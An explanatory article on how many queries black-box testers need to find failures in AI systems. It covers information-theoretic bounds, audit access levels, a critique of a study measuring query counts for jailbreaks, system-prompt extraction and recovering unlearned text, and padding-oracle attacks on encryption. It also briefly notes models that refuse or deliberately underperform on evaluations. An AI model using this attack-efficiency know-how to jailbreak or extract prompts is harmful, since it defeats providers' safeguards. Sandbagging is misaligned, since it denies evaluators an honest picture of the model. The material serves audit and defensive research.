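# How many queries it takes to find an AI system's hidden failures

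## What can be learned by asking questions alone

Query complexity is the number of questions the best possible strategy needs to learn a specific fact about a system whose inner workings are hidden. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where it mostly concerns well-defined mathematical objects. It matters for AI because most people outside an AI company can only send inputs to the company's models and look at the outputs. People looking for a way around a chatbot's safeguards work this way, and outside auditors testing those safeguards often do too. Both need to know how many inputs they will have to try.

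A *query* is one input together with the answer it gets. An *oracle* is any system that answers queries without showing how it reaches the answers. It can be as simple as a login page that replies "wrong password". *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) uses "oracle" and "black box" for the same situation, in which asking questions is the only way to learn about what is hidden. *Black-box access* means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Feedback is *binary* if the answer can take only two values, such as "blocked" and "not blocked".

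A questioner who chooses each query based on earlier answers is questioning *adaptively*. *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity* (Hamoudi, 2025) represents such a strategy as a tree. The questioner starts at the top, asks the question written there, goes left or right according to the answer, and continues until a branch ends in a conclusion. The length of the longest path is the largest number of queries the strategy may need. The query complexity of a problem is the smallest such number among all strategies that solve it for every possible hidden arrangement. It counts only queries, not the computation between them, so a problem can have a low query complexity and still take an enormous amount of calculation. A *query budget* is the number of queries that a particular questioner is able or allowed to make.

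### A million numbered inputs

Suppose a system accepts inputs numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and every input above some unknown number fails while the rest work. The questioner tries input 500,000. If it fails, the unknown number is below 500,000; if it works, the number is 500,000 or more. Either result eliminates half of the possibilities, and the next query, at 250,000 or 750,000, halves them again. After ten queries fewer than a thousand possibilities remain, and after twenty only one does, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Nineteen yes/no answers can distinguish only 524,288 cases, so no strategy can guarantee finishing sooner. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives the general rule that identifying one of N possibilities takes at least log₂ N queries.

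Suppose instead that exactly one of the million inputs fails, and that its position follows no pattern. If the questioner tries input 500,000 and it works, 999,999 candidates remain. The search will take about 500,000 queries on average. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* illustrates the same arithmetic with a phone directory in random order, where finding one entry means looking at half the names on average.

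If exactly one of a million inputs causes a failure and each query tests one input, finding it takes 999,999 queries in the worst case. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves this by imagining an opponent who has not yet decided which input fails. The opponent answers "no" to every query, which rules out only the input just tested. The failure could still be at any untested input, so the questioner cannot know where it is until only one is left.

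At one query per second, the first search takes twenty seconds and the second, for an isolated failure, takes nearly six days. Yet both systems have a million inputs and give one-bit answers, and both searches start with a million possibilities. Nowak explains that the first search is fast because its possibilities lie in a line, so some query always splits the remaining ones in half. No query does this when the failure is isolated. The number of queries depends much less on the number of inputs than on whether the answer for one input provides information about the others.

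Adaptive questioning helps enormously in the ordered case and hardly at all in the isolated case. In the ordered case, a questioner who had to write out every query beforehand would need 999,999 of them, since only a query on input 417,303 can distinguish a limit of 417,302 from a limit of 417,303. In the isolated case, earlier guesses are no help except to avoid repeats, as *Test-State Approach to the Quantum Search Problem* (2011) says of such a search.

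An AI system takes one input and produces a response to it. Angluin calls this a membership query, which returns one bit about one item. Other kinds of question would find the failure faster, but nobody can put them to a chatbot. Asking "Is the failure somewhere among the first 500,000 inputs?" would again let the questioner halve the remaining candidates. Another kind that Angluin studied does better still. The questioner proposes a set, asks whether it contains everything in the hidden set, and receives a counterexample if it does not. A single question of this kind can reveal the isolated item.

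### Four things a questioner may want

So far the task has been to locate something, but people who test AI systems have other goals too. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) is about cars and aircraft, but its distinctions carry over. It calls finding one failure falsification. Estimating how often failures occur is a separate task with its own methods, and proving that there are none is a third. Security researchers add a fourth, which is copying the system by rebuilding it from its answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this model extraction and lists it among the attacks on privacy.

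For the million inputs, these goals require very different numbers of queries. The middle column below allows for the possibility that no input fails, but the count is still twenty.

| Goal | Failures, if any, are all the inputs above one unknown number | No knowledge of how failures lie |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 1 query, on input 1,000,000 | Anything from 1 to 1,000,000 queries |
| Learn how often failures occur | 20 queries for the exact rate | A random sample for an estimate, every input for the exact rate |
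| Show that there are none | 1 query, on input 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 queries |
| Copy the system | 20 queries | 1,000,000 queries |

An attacker needs to find only one failure, such as an input that makes a chatbot produce instructions it should refuse to give, and can stop at the first success. The failure rate doesn't matter to the attacker, who loses only time and perhaps an account if a thousand attempts are blocked.

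Unlike an attacker, an auditor usually has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release or keep in use, which depends on how it handles inputs nobody has tried. Corso and colleagues note that acceptance and certification depend on the probability of failure, and that proving the absence of failures by sampling alone may take a prohibitive, possibly infinite, number of samples. A run of tests without failures makes the auditor more confident but proves nothing about the untried inputs. An important exception in practice is when a company claims that its system never does a certain thing. One counterexample refutes that claim, so refuting it is as easy for the auditor as finding a failure is for an attacker, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove the claim.

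*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a standard for audits that allows them to miss rare failures. Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model reacts to an applicant's postcode. The auditor sends pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and looks for a pair with different outcomes. The standard uses two small numbers, ε and δ. If more than a fraction ε of all possible pairs would get different outcomes, the auditor must report a reaction with probability at least 1 − δ. If no pair would, the auditor must never report one. If the fraction is above zero but no more than ε, there is no guarantee, because a finite budget cannot support one. The auditor can meet this standard by sending random pairs, and the number needed is proportional to (1/ε) × log(1/δ). To catch a reaction that affects more than one pair in a thousand, with at most a 5% chance of missing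 it, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs. Showing that there are no failures would mean shrinking ε to zero, and the number of pairs grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Some facts about a model cannot be learned by asking it questions, no matter how many are asked. Yadav and colleagues call a property *testable* if any two models that give the same answer to every input must either both have the property or both lack it. Whether a model reacts to postcodes is testable, but whether a certain book was in its training data is strictly not, because two models could give identical answers to every input even if only one was trained on the book.

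### The ladder of feedback

Real systems often return more than "works" or "fails". *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-step scale for the output of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as "dog" and "car". At the lowest step, the questioner sees only the most likely label, which amounts to one bit per query when there are two classes. The second step adds that label's probability, the third gives the few most likely labels with their probabilities, and the fourth gives all labels with their probabilities. At the highest step, the questioner sees the *logits*, the raw scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities.

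A chat system's outputs can similarly be ranked by how much information they give. The least informative is whether a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones, blocked the exchange. The text of the reply gives more, since it may be a full answer, a partial one or a refusal with reasons. Next come the probabilities of each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the reply, and then the logits, the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed.

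The visible reasoning that many models write before they answer is harder to classify, because it is only text but can provide evidence that scores don't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it helps evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming, which is often what an auditor is unsure about.

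*XAudit* gives an extreme example of how much a richer answer can reduce the number of queries. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is above or below a threshold. Learning such a classifier from labels alone takes a number of queries that grows with the number of features. But one query is enough to check whether the classifier uses a particular feature, such as postcode, if the label comes with a counterfactual explanation, meaning the closest input that would have received the opposite label. The shortest path from an input to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and for a linear classifier that direction matches the weights. So if the postcode is the same in the original input and the counterfactual, its weight is zero and it has no effect on the label.

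More detailed answers do not always help, though. Yadav and colleagues also tried anchor explanations, which mark out a region around the input where the label stays the same. Typical anchors reduced the number of queries in their experiments, but in the worst case an anchor adds no information beyond the label itself. Returning only labels does not make a system safe, either. NIST reports that neural networks are vulnerable both to attacks that use scores and to attacks that use only the final label.

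### Black box, grey box, white box

Whoever runs a system decides how much access an outsider gets, including whether they can look inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its words or the activity of some of its artificial neurons. White-box access is full access to the model: the weights (the numbers that training produced), all the internal activity, the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and the ability to train the model further. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results.

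White-box access can make queries unnecessary. Someone who could read the program behind the million numbered inputs might find a line that makes it fail above 417,302. Large neural networks contain no such line. Corso and colleagues therefore define a black box as a system that is either unknown or too complex to reason about, and they put networks with millions or billions of weights in the second group. Even the owner of such a network tests it largely by trying inputs. The owner can choose them better, though, by using gradients to see which changes to an input are worth making. A tester without gradients has to find those changes through queries.

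Definitions of grey-box access differ. Charnock and colleagues class access to a model's raw reasoning as black-box, and access to token probabilities, logits and the responses of safety filters as grey-box. They also class some further training of the model as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that deploys another company's model and holds the logs and the standing instructions, but nothing from inside the model. NIST's grey-box attacker might know a network's design but not its weights. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "grey-box audit" unless the auditor lists what each query returned.

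Sources differ somewhat on how much an audit can do with black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues stress its limits. Auditors cannot cover all the possible inputs, so they have to guess which are relevant, and they cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. These positions are compatible, since the minimum access every audit should have may still not be enough.

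*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Time is also short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

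## How much one answer can reveal

In the search for a limit among a million numbered inputs, every answer halved the remaining possibilities, while in the search for one isolated failure, nearly every answer ruled out only one candidate. An answer of "works" or "fails" can therefore reveal very different amounts. Information theory measures this amount in bits and uses it to calculate a minimum number of queries that no strategy can beat.

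### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each one. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. K equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ K, which is 19.9 bits for a million inputs. Entropy is low when one outcome is nearly certain. For example, someone who is 99% sure that a chatbot will refuse a request has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

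*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an answer reduces entropy. If T is the unknown thing and Z is the answer, then

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

where H(T) is the entropy of T before the answer and H(T|Z) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose exactly one of four inputs fails, and each is equally likely to be the one, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A question that covered two inputs at once would leave two candidates, or 1 bit, so its answer would be worth 1 bit. A query that tests a single input has a one-in-four chance of finding the failure, which leaves nothing to learn, and a three-in-four chance of leaving three candidates, or 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the answer is worth 0.81.

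With a million inputs, a query that halves the possibilities still gives 1 bit, but the first test for an isolated failure gives only about 0.00002 bits. At that rate, it takes more than 900,000 queries to collect the 19.9 bits needed to identify one input among a million.

A yes/no answer can reveal at most 1 bit. A written reply can reveal more, but only information about T counts. A 300-word refusal that always has the same wording reveals no more than the word "blocked".

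### A minimum for any strategy

There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n yes/no answers. If there are more than 2ⁿ possibilities to distinguish, at least two of them produce the same sequence, and the questioner cannot tell them apart. Identifying one of K possibilities therefore takes at least log₂ K yes/no answers, which is Nowak's rule. More generally, if no answer can provide more than b bits of information, whatever the questioner already knows, identifying one of K possibilities takes at least (log₂ K)/b answers.

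*Group Testing* (2019), a monograph on finding defective items by testing many at once, calls this the counting bound and notes that it applies to both adaptive tests and tests fixed in advance. Adaptive questioning does not lower the minimum number of questions, but it can make that minimum achievable, as in the example of the million inputs with a single limit.

The counting bound assumes that the questioner wants to be certain. Fano's inequality, which dates from the early 1950s, extends it to a questioner who accepts some risk of a wrong conclusion. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give its standard form for K equally likely possibilities, which in bits is

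P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K

Here I is the mutual information between the truth and the questioner's final estimate. It cannot exceed the information that all the answers together reveal about the truth. The initial uncertainty is log₂ K bits, and the error can be small only if the answers remove most of it. An error of at most ε requires at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits of information from the answers.

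For a million inputs and a 10% risk of error, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 16.9 bits, or 17 yes/no answers. The true minimum is 20, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 cases, and a questioner who stops there will be right at most 52% of the time. Fano's bound can therefore be well below the true minimum. Any proposed formula for a minimum can be tested by looking for a method that succeeds with fewer queries, since finding one proves the formula wrong.

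If there are only two possibilities, the standard form of the inequality is useless because it gives a negative information requirement. A sharper form gives a requirement of 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. That is 0.92 bits for a 1% error and 0.99998 bits for an error of one in a million. The requirement never exceeds 1 bit, because the answer to a yes/no question contains at most 1 bit.

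### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose each answer is right only 60% of the time, independently of the others. An answer to a balanced yes/no question then reduces the questioner's uncertainty from 1 bit to h(0.4), or 0.971 bits, so it provides 0.029 bits of information. At that rate, collecting the 20 bits needed for the 20-question search takes roughly 690 questions.

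| Share of answers that are right | Bits per answer | Queries for a 20-bit search |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 690 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | about 69,000 |

Occasional errors only slightly reduce the information an answer carries, but the loss grows steeply as accuracy approaches chance, or 50%. Near that point, the information shrinks with the square of the distance from chance. Answers that are right 51% of the time are ten times closer to chance than answers that are right 60% of the time, so they carry a hundredth of the information.

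Division gives a minimum number of queries, and for this kind of search that minimum is close to the number needed. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) treats the hidden position as a message and each query as one use of a noisy telephone line. For long searches, the average number of queries calculated by this division is both necessary and sufficient to make the chance of error approach zero.

How much does extra certainty cost? Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact answer for long searches, and it is a sum of two terms. With n positions, an error tolerance of δ, and answers that are wrong with probability p, the average number of queries is about

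(1 − δ) log₂ n / I + 2 log₂(1/δ) / D

where I is the information per answer and D is (1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p). The first term pays for locating the position and the second for being sure of it. When answers are right 60% of the time, I is 0.029 and D is 0.117. A 20-bit search with a 1% error then takes roughly 795 queries, and reducing the error to one in a million raises the total only to about 1,030. D is four times as large as I, a difference that matters for the formula examined below.

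*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers searches in which errors are more common in one direction than the other. Suppose inputs below the limit never fail and inputs above it fail on 20% of attempts. These failure rates are 20 points apart, as are 40% and 60%, but a single failure now proves that the input is above the limit. An answer can reveal up to 0.11 bits, and the target for a 20-bit search falls from 690 queries to about 180.

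All these figures assume that errors are independent. Repeating a query lets a tester average out the randomness in a chatbot's wording, but it reveals nothing new about a classifier that makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input. Gu and Xu mention a version of the sorting problem in which the algorithm may compare each pair of items only once, so it cannot average out a wrong comparison. In that version, no algorithm can sort all the items correctly with near certainty.

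### Settling one yes/no question

Often the questioner only wants to settle one yes/no question, such as whether a model has a certain hidden instruction. The obvious method is to fix the number of queries in advance and take the majority answer. If answers are right 60% of the time, about 130 queries reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1%.

A *sequential test* needs fewer queries because it has no fixed length. Abraham Wald developed the method for quality control in factories. In the version that Gu and Xu describe, the questioner starts at even odds, updates them after each answer, and stops when either "yes" or "no" reaches 99% probability. If answers are 60% reliable, each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. The odds must reach 99 to 1, which takes a lead of 12 answers, since 1.5¹² is about 130. The correct answer's lead grows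 by an average of 0.2 per query, so the test takes about 60 queries on average. Some runs take longer, and runs in which the answers mostly agree end sooner.

Adding up the bits from each answer gives the most that a set of answers could reveal. The real total is often less, because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones have shown. For example, sixty answers worth 0.029 bits each add up to 1.7 bits, which is more than the question contains.

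The questioner's initial beliefs also matter. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) compares a source that never produces a certain result with one that sometimes does. To put numbers on this example, suppose an AI system either never fails or fails on 5% of queries. An auditor who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is flawed, and wants to cut the risk of a wrong verdict to one in ten thousand, needs 45 queries. One failure would prove the system flawed, and 45 queries would catch a flawed system nine times in ten. An auditor who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the system is *flawless*, and wants the same final risk, needs about 180 clean results in a row.

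### Measuring leaks from language models

Kaneko and Baldwin applied these ideas to attacks on language models in *Bits Leaked per Query* (October 2025). They defined leakage as the mutual information between what a service shows after one query and what the attacker wants to know. Then they measured how the number of queries an attack needed changed as the service showed more.

The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The first task was to recover a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The second was jailbreaking, or getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. The third was relearning, or recovering text that researchers had trained the model to forget. All three tasks used the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 models, but only jailbreaking used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1.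 No attempt could use more than 2,000 queries.

Success took about a thousand queries with only the text of the answers, about a hundred with token probabilities as well, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate the extra leakage at around half a bit per query, which is small given how much the number of queries fell.

Plotting the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales, gives a line with a slope of −1 if doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 with adaptive questioning, and from −0.32 to +0.26 with fixed questioning, which did not respond to earlier answers. Extra leakage therefore hardly helped fixed questioning, and for some models the number of queries rose slightly with it. This contrast is partly built into the experiment, because the fixed method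 ignored token probabilities and so could not have become faster when they were shown. The contrast still illustrates that leaked information does not affect the number of queries unless the questioner uses it.

Lowering the randomness of the models' word choice reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries an attack needed, and the slope stayed near −1. A provider could therefore slow attacks without hiding any type of output, though its chatbot's answers would become more repetitive.

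The absolute numbers are less reliable than the slopes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need very different numbers of queries. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply as harmful in any category, whether or not the reply would have been of real use to anyone. Recovered text counted if it was at least 80% similar to the original by a standard measure of overlap. The cap of 2,000 also hides how many queries the hardest cases would have needed. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the two researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, acknowledges that the leakage figures are estimates from a trained model.

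### Why the proposed minimum is wrong

Kaneko and Baldwin go further than the inverse relation. According to their Theorem 1, any strategy with an error of at most ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that one query can leak. They present this as a limit that no attacker can beat and that providers can use to set safety margins.

One perfectly reliable answer settles a yes/no question with no error. That answer carries 1 bit, so the formula gives a minimum of log₂(100), or 6.6 queries, for a 1% error. When answers are right 60% of the time, the formula gives 229 queries, while the majority vote needs about 130 and the sequential test about 60 on average. A minimum cannot be higher than what a known method achieves, so the theorem is false for yes/no questions.

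The proof starts correctly, with Fano's inequality. Together, the answers must supply at least H(T), the initial uncertainty, minus the uncertainty that the tolerated error allows to remain. Kaneko and Baldwin then note that this remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the answers must supply at least log₂(1/ε) bits. That doesn't follow, because subtracting something smaller than log₂(1/ε) from H(T) shows only that the answers must supply more than H(T) − log₂(1/ε). For a yes/no question and a 1% error, this is 1 − 6.6, a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum. The sharper form of Fano's inequality requires 0.92 bits, which means one perfectly reliable answer or at least 32 answers of 60% reliability. Both figures are consistent with what the known methods achieve.

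The version that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published in 2025 contains the same theorem and the same faulty step. It changes only the wording of an assumption about the independence of the answers. MBZUAI's late November 2025 article still presents the formula as a minimum.

The error matters most for jailbreaking, where the paper treats the target as a yes/no flag. For a long hidden text, the formula gives a valid but very weak minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin derive the correct requirement for K possibilities, (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits, and then replace it with log₂(1/ε), which is valid when K is large enough. At an error rate ε of 1%, that means at least 211 possibilities. But if the hidden text contains 1,000 bits of uncertainty, recovering it exactly takes at least 989 bits of information. The simplified formula gives a minimum of only 6.6 bits because it leaves out the size of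 the secret, which determines nearly all of the information needed.

The theorem also doesn't match the attacks, because it concerns someone trying to infer a property from the answers, while a jailbreaker is trying to find an input that works. An attacker can know for certain that every attempt so far has failed and still not know which input would succeed, as with the isolated failure among a million inputs.

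In Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, the number of queries an attacker needs grows with log(1/ε) for any fixed leakage above zero, and at zero leakage no number of queries is enough to infer anything. The formula doesn't support their description of a sudden change in difficulty, in which an attacker needs about 1/ε queries if a service leaks almost nothing but only log(1/ε) if it leaks even a little.

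A minimum that is too high gives false reassurance. A provider that trusted the figure of 229 might think it safe to allow each user 200 queries, but an attacker using a sequential test would usually finish within that limit. MBZUAI's article also gives a sounder rule. If a service leaks I bits per query and allows N queries an hour, an attacker gains at most N × I bits an hour. This is the counting bound again, and it holds if I is the most any query can reveal, whatever the attacker has already learned.

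### What remains of the inverse relation

For yes/no questions with both answers equally likely at the start, the same formula gives a correct maximum for the number of queries needed. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) proves that log₂(1/ε) divided by this divergence is always enough samples to tell which of two sources produced them. The divergence measures how different the two sources are, from 0 for identical sources to 1 bit for sources that never produce the same thing. If both sources are equally likely, it equals the mutual information between one sample and the identity of the source. With 60%-reliable answers, the formula therefore gives 229 queries as sufficient, though 130 are enough with a majority vote.

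For weak signals and equal starting odds, Pensia and colleagues describe a matching minimum number of queries, which also grows as log(1/ε) divided by a measure of how different the sources are, up to a constant factor. The inverse relation therefore gives the right rate of growth in this setting. If the reliability of the answers falls from 60% to 55%, each answer carries about a quarter as much information, and the sequential test goes from about 60 queries to about 230. At both reliability levels, the formula gives roughly four times the true average, because the number of queries needed for certainty depends on D, which is about four times I for weak signals.

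The slopes near −1 in the experiments are evidence for this rate of growth, but not for the minimum itself. No adaptive attack used fewer queries than the formula gives, but the attacks were much less efficient than an ideal questioner, so this would have been true even if the formula set the minimum too high.

### Reducing a rich answer to one bit

Since the amount of information each answer leaks affects how many queries an attacker needs, a provider might hope to slow attackers down by showing only "blocked" or "not blocked". How much this slows them depends on the threshold between the two answers.

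Suppose a system is one of two types, and one reply in a hundred contains an unmistakable sign of which type it is, while the others reveal nothing. A tester who reads every reply needs about 390 of them to identify the type with a 1% chance of error, because the sign is then very likely to appear at least once. Now suppose the tester records only a best guess for each reply, tossing a coin when there is no sign, and then chooses the type guessed most often. Each guess is right 50.5% of the time, and the tester needs about 54,000 replies for the same accuracy.

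Richter and colleagues analysed this kind of vote in general. If the divergence is d, a number of samples proportional to 1/d is enough for a tester who uses all the evidence. For a tester who counts separate guesses, the number they guarantee to be enough grows as 1/d². The vote gives a guess based on strong evidence the same weight as one that is little better than a coin toss.

In this example, the tester can avoid the loss entirely by recording a different bit. If the tester notes only whether each reply contained the sign of the first type, 390 replies are again enough. Pensia and colleagues proved more generally that, when the bit is chosen in the best way, reducing each sample to one bit multiplies the number of samples needed by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the original number. People outside an AI company can't choose the bit, because the provider decides what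 "blocked" means. Withholding feedback can therefore slow an attacker a great deal, but it may have little effect if the remaining bit happens to separate the cases the attacker cares about.

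## How one-bit leaks broke encryption

Cryptographers learned how much a single bit can reveal when attackers used "valid" and "invalid" replies to decrypt messages without the key. The first practical attack of this kind appeared in 1998, and variants still worked 25 years later. Because a cipher's rules are public and its secret is an exact value, researchers could both calculate and measure how many queries each attack needed.

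### Padding and the server's reply

Many ciphers encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size, often 16 bytes. A byte is eight bits, so it has 256 possible values. Messages rarely fill their last block exactly, so the sender fills the rest with *padding*, bytes in a pattern that the receiver can recognise and remove. In one common pattern, the value of each padding byte is the number of padding bytes, so one byte of padding has the value 1, two bytes each have the value 2, and so on.

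A server normally returns an error when it decrypts a message and finds incorrect padding. An attacker can alter someone else's encrypted message and send it to the server. The attacker never sees the decrypted result, but the presence or absence of an error shows whether it ends in correct padding. A server that reveals this is called a *padding oracle*.

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that one bit, whether the server accepts a message's padding, is enough to decrypt whole messages in cipher block chaining (CBC), a standard way of encrypting anything longer than one block. In CBC, changing one encrypted block makes a predictable change at the same position in the next decrypted block. An attacker can therefore try all 256 possible changes to the last byte of a secret block. One of them turns the byte into a 1, which is correct padding, and the server's reply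 reveals which one. From that change, the attacker can work out the original byte. Each recovered byte lets the attacker test the one before it.

Recovering a byte takes at most 256 tries, so a 16-byte block takes at most 4,096, not counting an occasional extra query to rule out a longer padding pattern. Guessing the whole block at once could take 2¹²⁸ tries, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A byte takes 128 tries on average, which gives Vaudenay's figure of 1,024 queries for an 8-byte block.

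Within each byte, the attacker tries one value after another, which is as crude as searching for an isolated failure. Getting a separate answer for each byte greatly reduces the number of queries, because the sixteen searches add up instead of multiplying. A better question could reduce it further, since the counting bound for 128 unknown bits is 128 yes/no answers and Vaudenay's attack uses about 16 times as many on average.

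### From a million queries to a thousand

Four years before Vaudenay, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* attacked a different kind of cipher, RSA. Anyone can encrypt a message with an RSA public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Web browsers used RSA to send secret keys to servers under SSL, the protocol for secure web connections that later became TLS.

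RSA treats a message as a large number, typically 1,024 bits long at the time. The padding standard required this number to begin with two fixed bytes, 0 and 2, followed by random filler, and many servers reported an error if it did not. RSA also has an algebraic weakness that lets an attacker multiply the hidden number by any chosen factor, without knowing the number, by altering the encrypted message. The product wraps round to zero whenever it reaches a public limit.

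If the server accepts the product, the product's first two bytes must be right, which places it in a narrow, known range. Only hidden numbers in certain intervals could have produced it, so the attacker discards the rest. Further acceptances narrow the intervals until one number is left. Bleichenbacher expected this to take about a million (2²⁰) queries, and needed between 300,000 and 2 million in tests. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers for him and found that two leaked the necessary bit.

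The attacker uses most of those queries waiting for an acceptance. With a 1,024-bit key, a random product passes about once in 183,000 tries, so the first reply gives only about 0.0001 bits of information. Once a single interval remains, the attacker can choose factors that pass much more often and repeatedly halve the interval. *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (Bardou, Focardi and colleagues, 2012) applies Bleichenbacher's formula to this case. Of about 372,000 expected queries, about 366,000 go to the initial search and fewer than 6,000 to the halving, which recovers nearly all of the secret.

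A new version of the padding standard introduced a different scheme, OAEP, which its designers expected to resist such attacks. Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (2001) showed that software using OAEP could easily leak a bit that was far more useful to an attacker. The software first checked that the decrypted number was below a fixed threshold, then checked that nobody had tampered with the message. An attacker who could tell which check had failed learned whether the number was below the threshold.

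This question is much more useful to an attacker, because a well-chosen factor makes both answers about equally likely, so each reply roughly halves the range. Manger's attack needs about 1,100 queries for a 1,024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key. With the 1,024-bit key, 1,016 bits are unknown because the first byte is always zero, so the attack is within about 10% of the counting bound.

Bardou and colleagues returned to the older padding, which smartcards and security tokens still used in 2012. They improved Bleichenbacher's method, partly by skipping factors that earlier replies had ruled out. They also measured how the number of queries depended on what a device checked before replying "valid". The table gives their averages for a 1,024-bit key, with Manger's attack for comparison. The last column divides the number of unknown bits, a little over 1,000, by the number of queries.

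| Meaning of "valid" | Year of method | Average queries | Bits gained per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding correct and message exactly the expected length | 2012 | 18,040,221 | 0.00006 |
| Padding correct | 1998 | 215,982 | 0.005 |
| Padding correct | 2012 | 49,001 | 0.02 |
| First two bytes correct | 1998 | 38,625 | 0.03 |
| First two bytes correct | 2012 | 9,374 | 0.11 |
| Number below a threshold (OAEP) | 2001 | about 1,100 | 0.92 |

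Using the better method with the same bit cut the average number of queries more than fourfold, and using the more informative bit with the same method cut it more than fivefold. Together, the two changes reduced the average from 215,982 queries to 9,374, and half of the attacks finished within 3,768.

The most careless check leaks the most. A device that looks only at the first two bytes accepts one random product in 65,536 instead of one in 183,000, so the attacker gets a "valid" sooner. An early acceptance also tends to leave just one interval, which lets the attacker go straight to halving. The strictest check makes acceptances so rare that the average rises to 18 million queries, but this mostly just delays the attacker. Bardou and colleagues calculated that bank security hardware, which can decrypt over 1,000 messages a second, would reveal the secret in a little over three hours in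 a typical case.

They broke five of the eight smartcards and tokens they tested with this attack, in estimated median times of 89 seconds to 92 minutes. The other three escaped by luck. Their checks were even looser, accepting so many malformed messages that "valid" no longer confined the hidden number to a known narrow range. Researchers extended the attack in 2014 to systems that accept any first byte, according to Kario (2023) in *Everlasting ROBOT*.

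### Hiding the reply

The OAEP standard already required the same error message for every failure, but Manger explained why this defence was fragile. A misspelling or a missing full stop in one of the messages is enough to tell them apart. Logs often record the real cause, and more people can read a server's logs than can use its private key. The time a reply takes can also show how far the software got. In OAEP, an attacker could attach a very long parameter that the server processed only after the number had passed the first check. Manger remarked that a 10-megabyte parameter would make the difference long enough to time with a wristwatch.

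Another defence is to end the connection after a padding error, as TLS did. Vaudenay called this a *bomb oracle*, because it "explodes" at the first wrong guess. An attacker with one connection has a 1-in-256 chance of learning the last byte of a block, and a 1-in-65,536 chance of learning the last two. But some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password again, so an attacker can spread the guesses over many connections.

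TLS also attached an authentication tag to each message, a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute. The sender computed the tag before adding the padding, so the receiver had to process the padding before checking the tag. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, skipped the tag check if the padding was wrong, so its error messages arrived sooner in those cases. Later versions of the TLS standard called for checking the tag anyway. This would still leave a small timing difference, which the standard described as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

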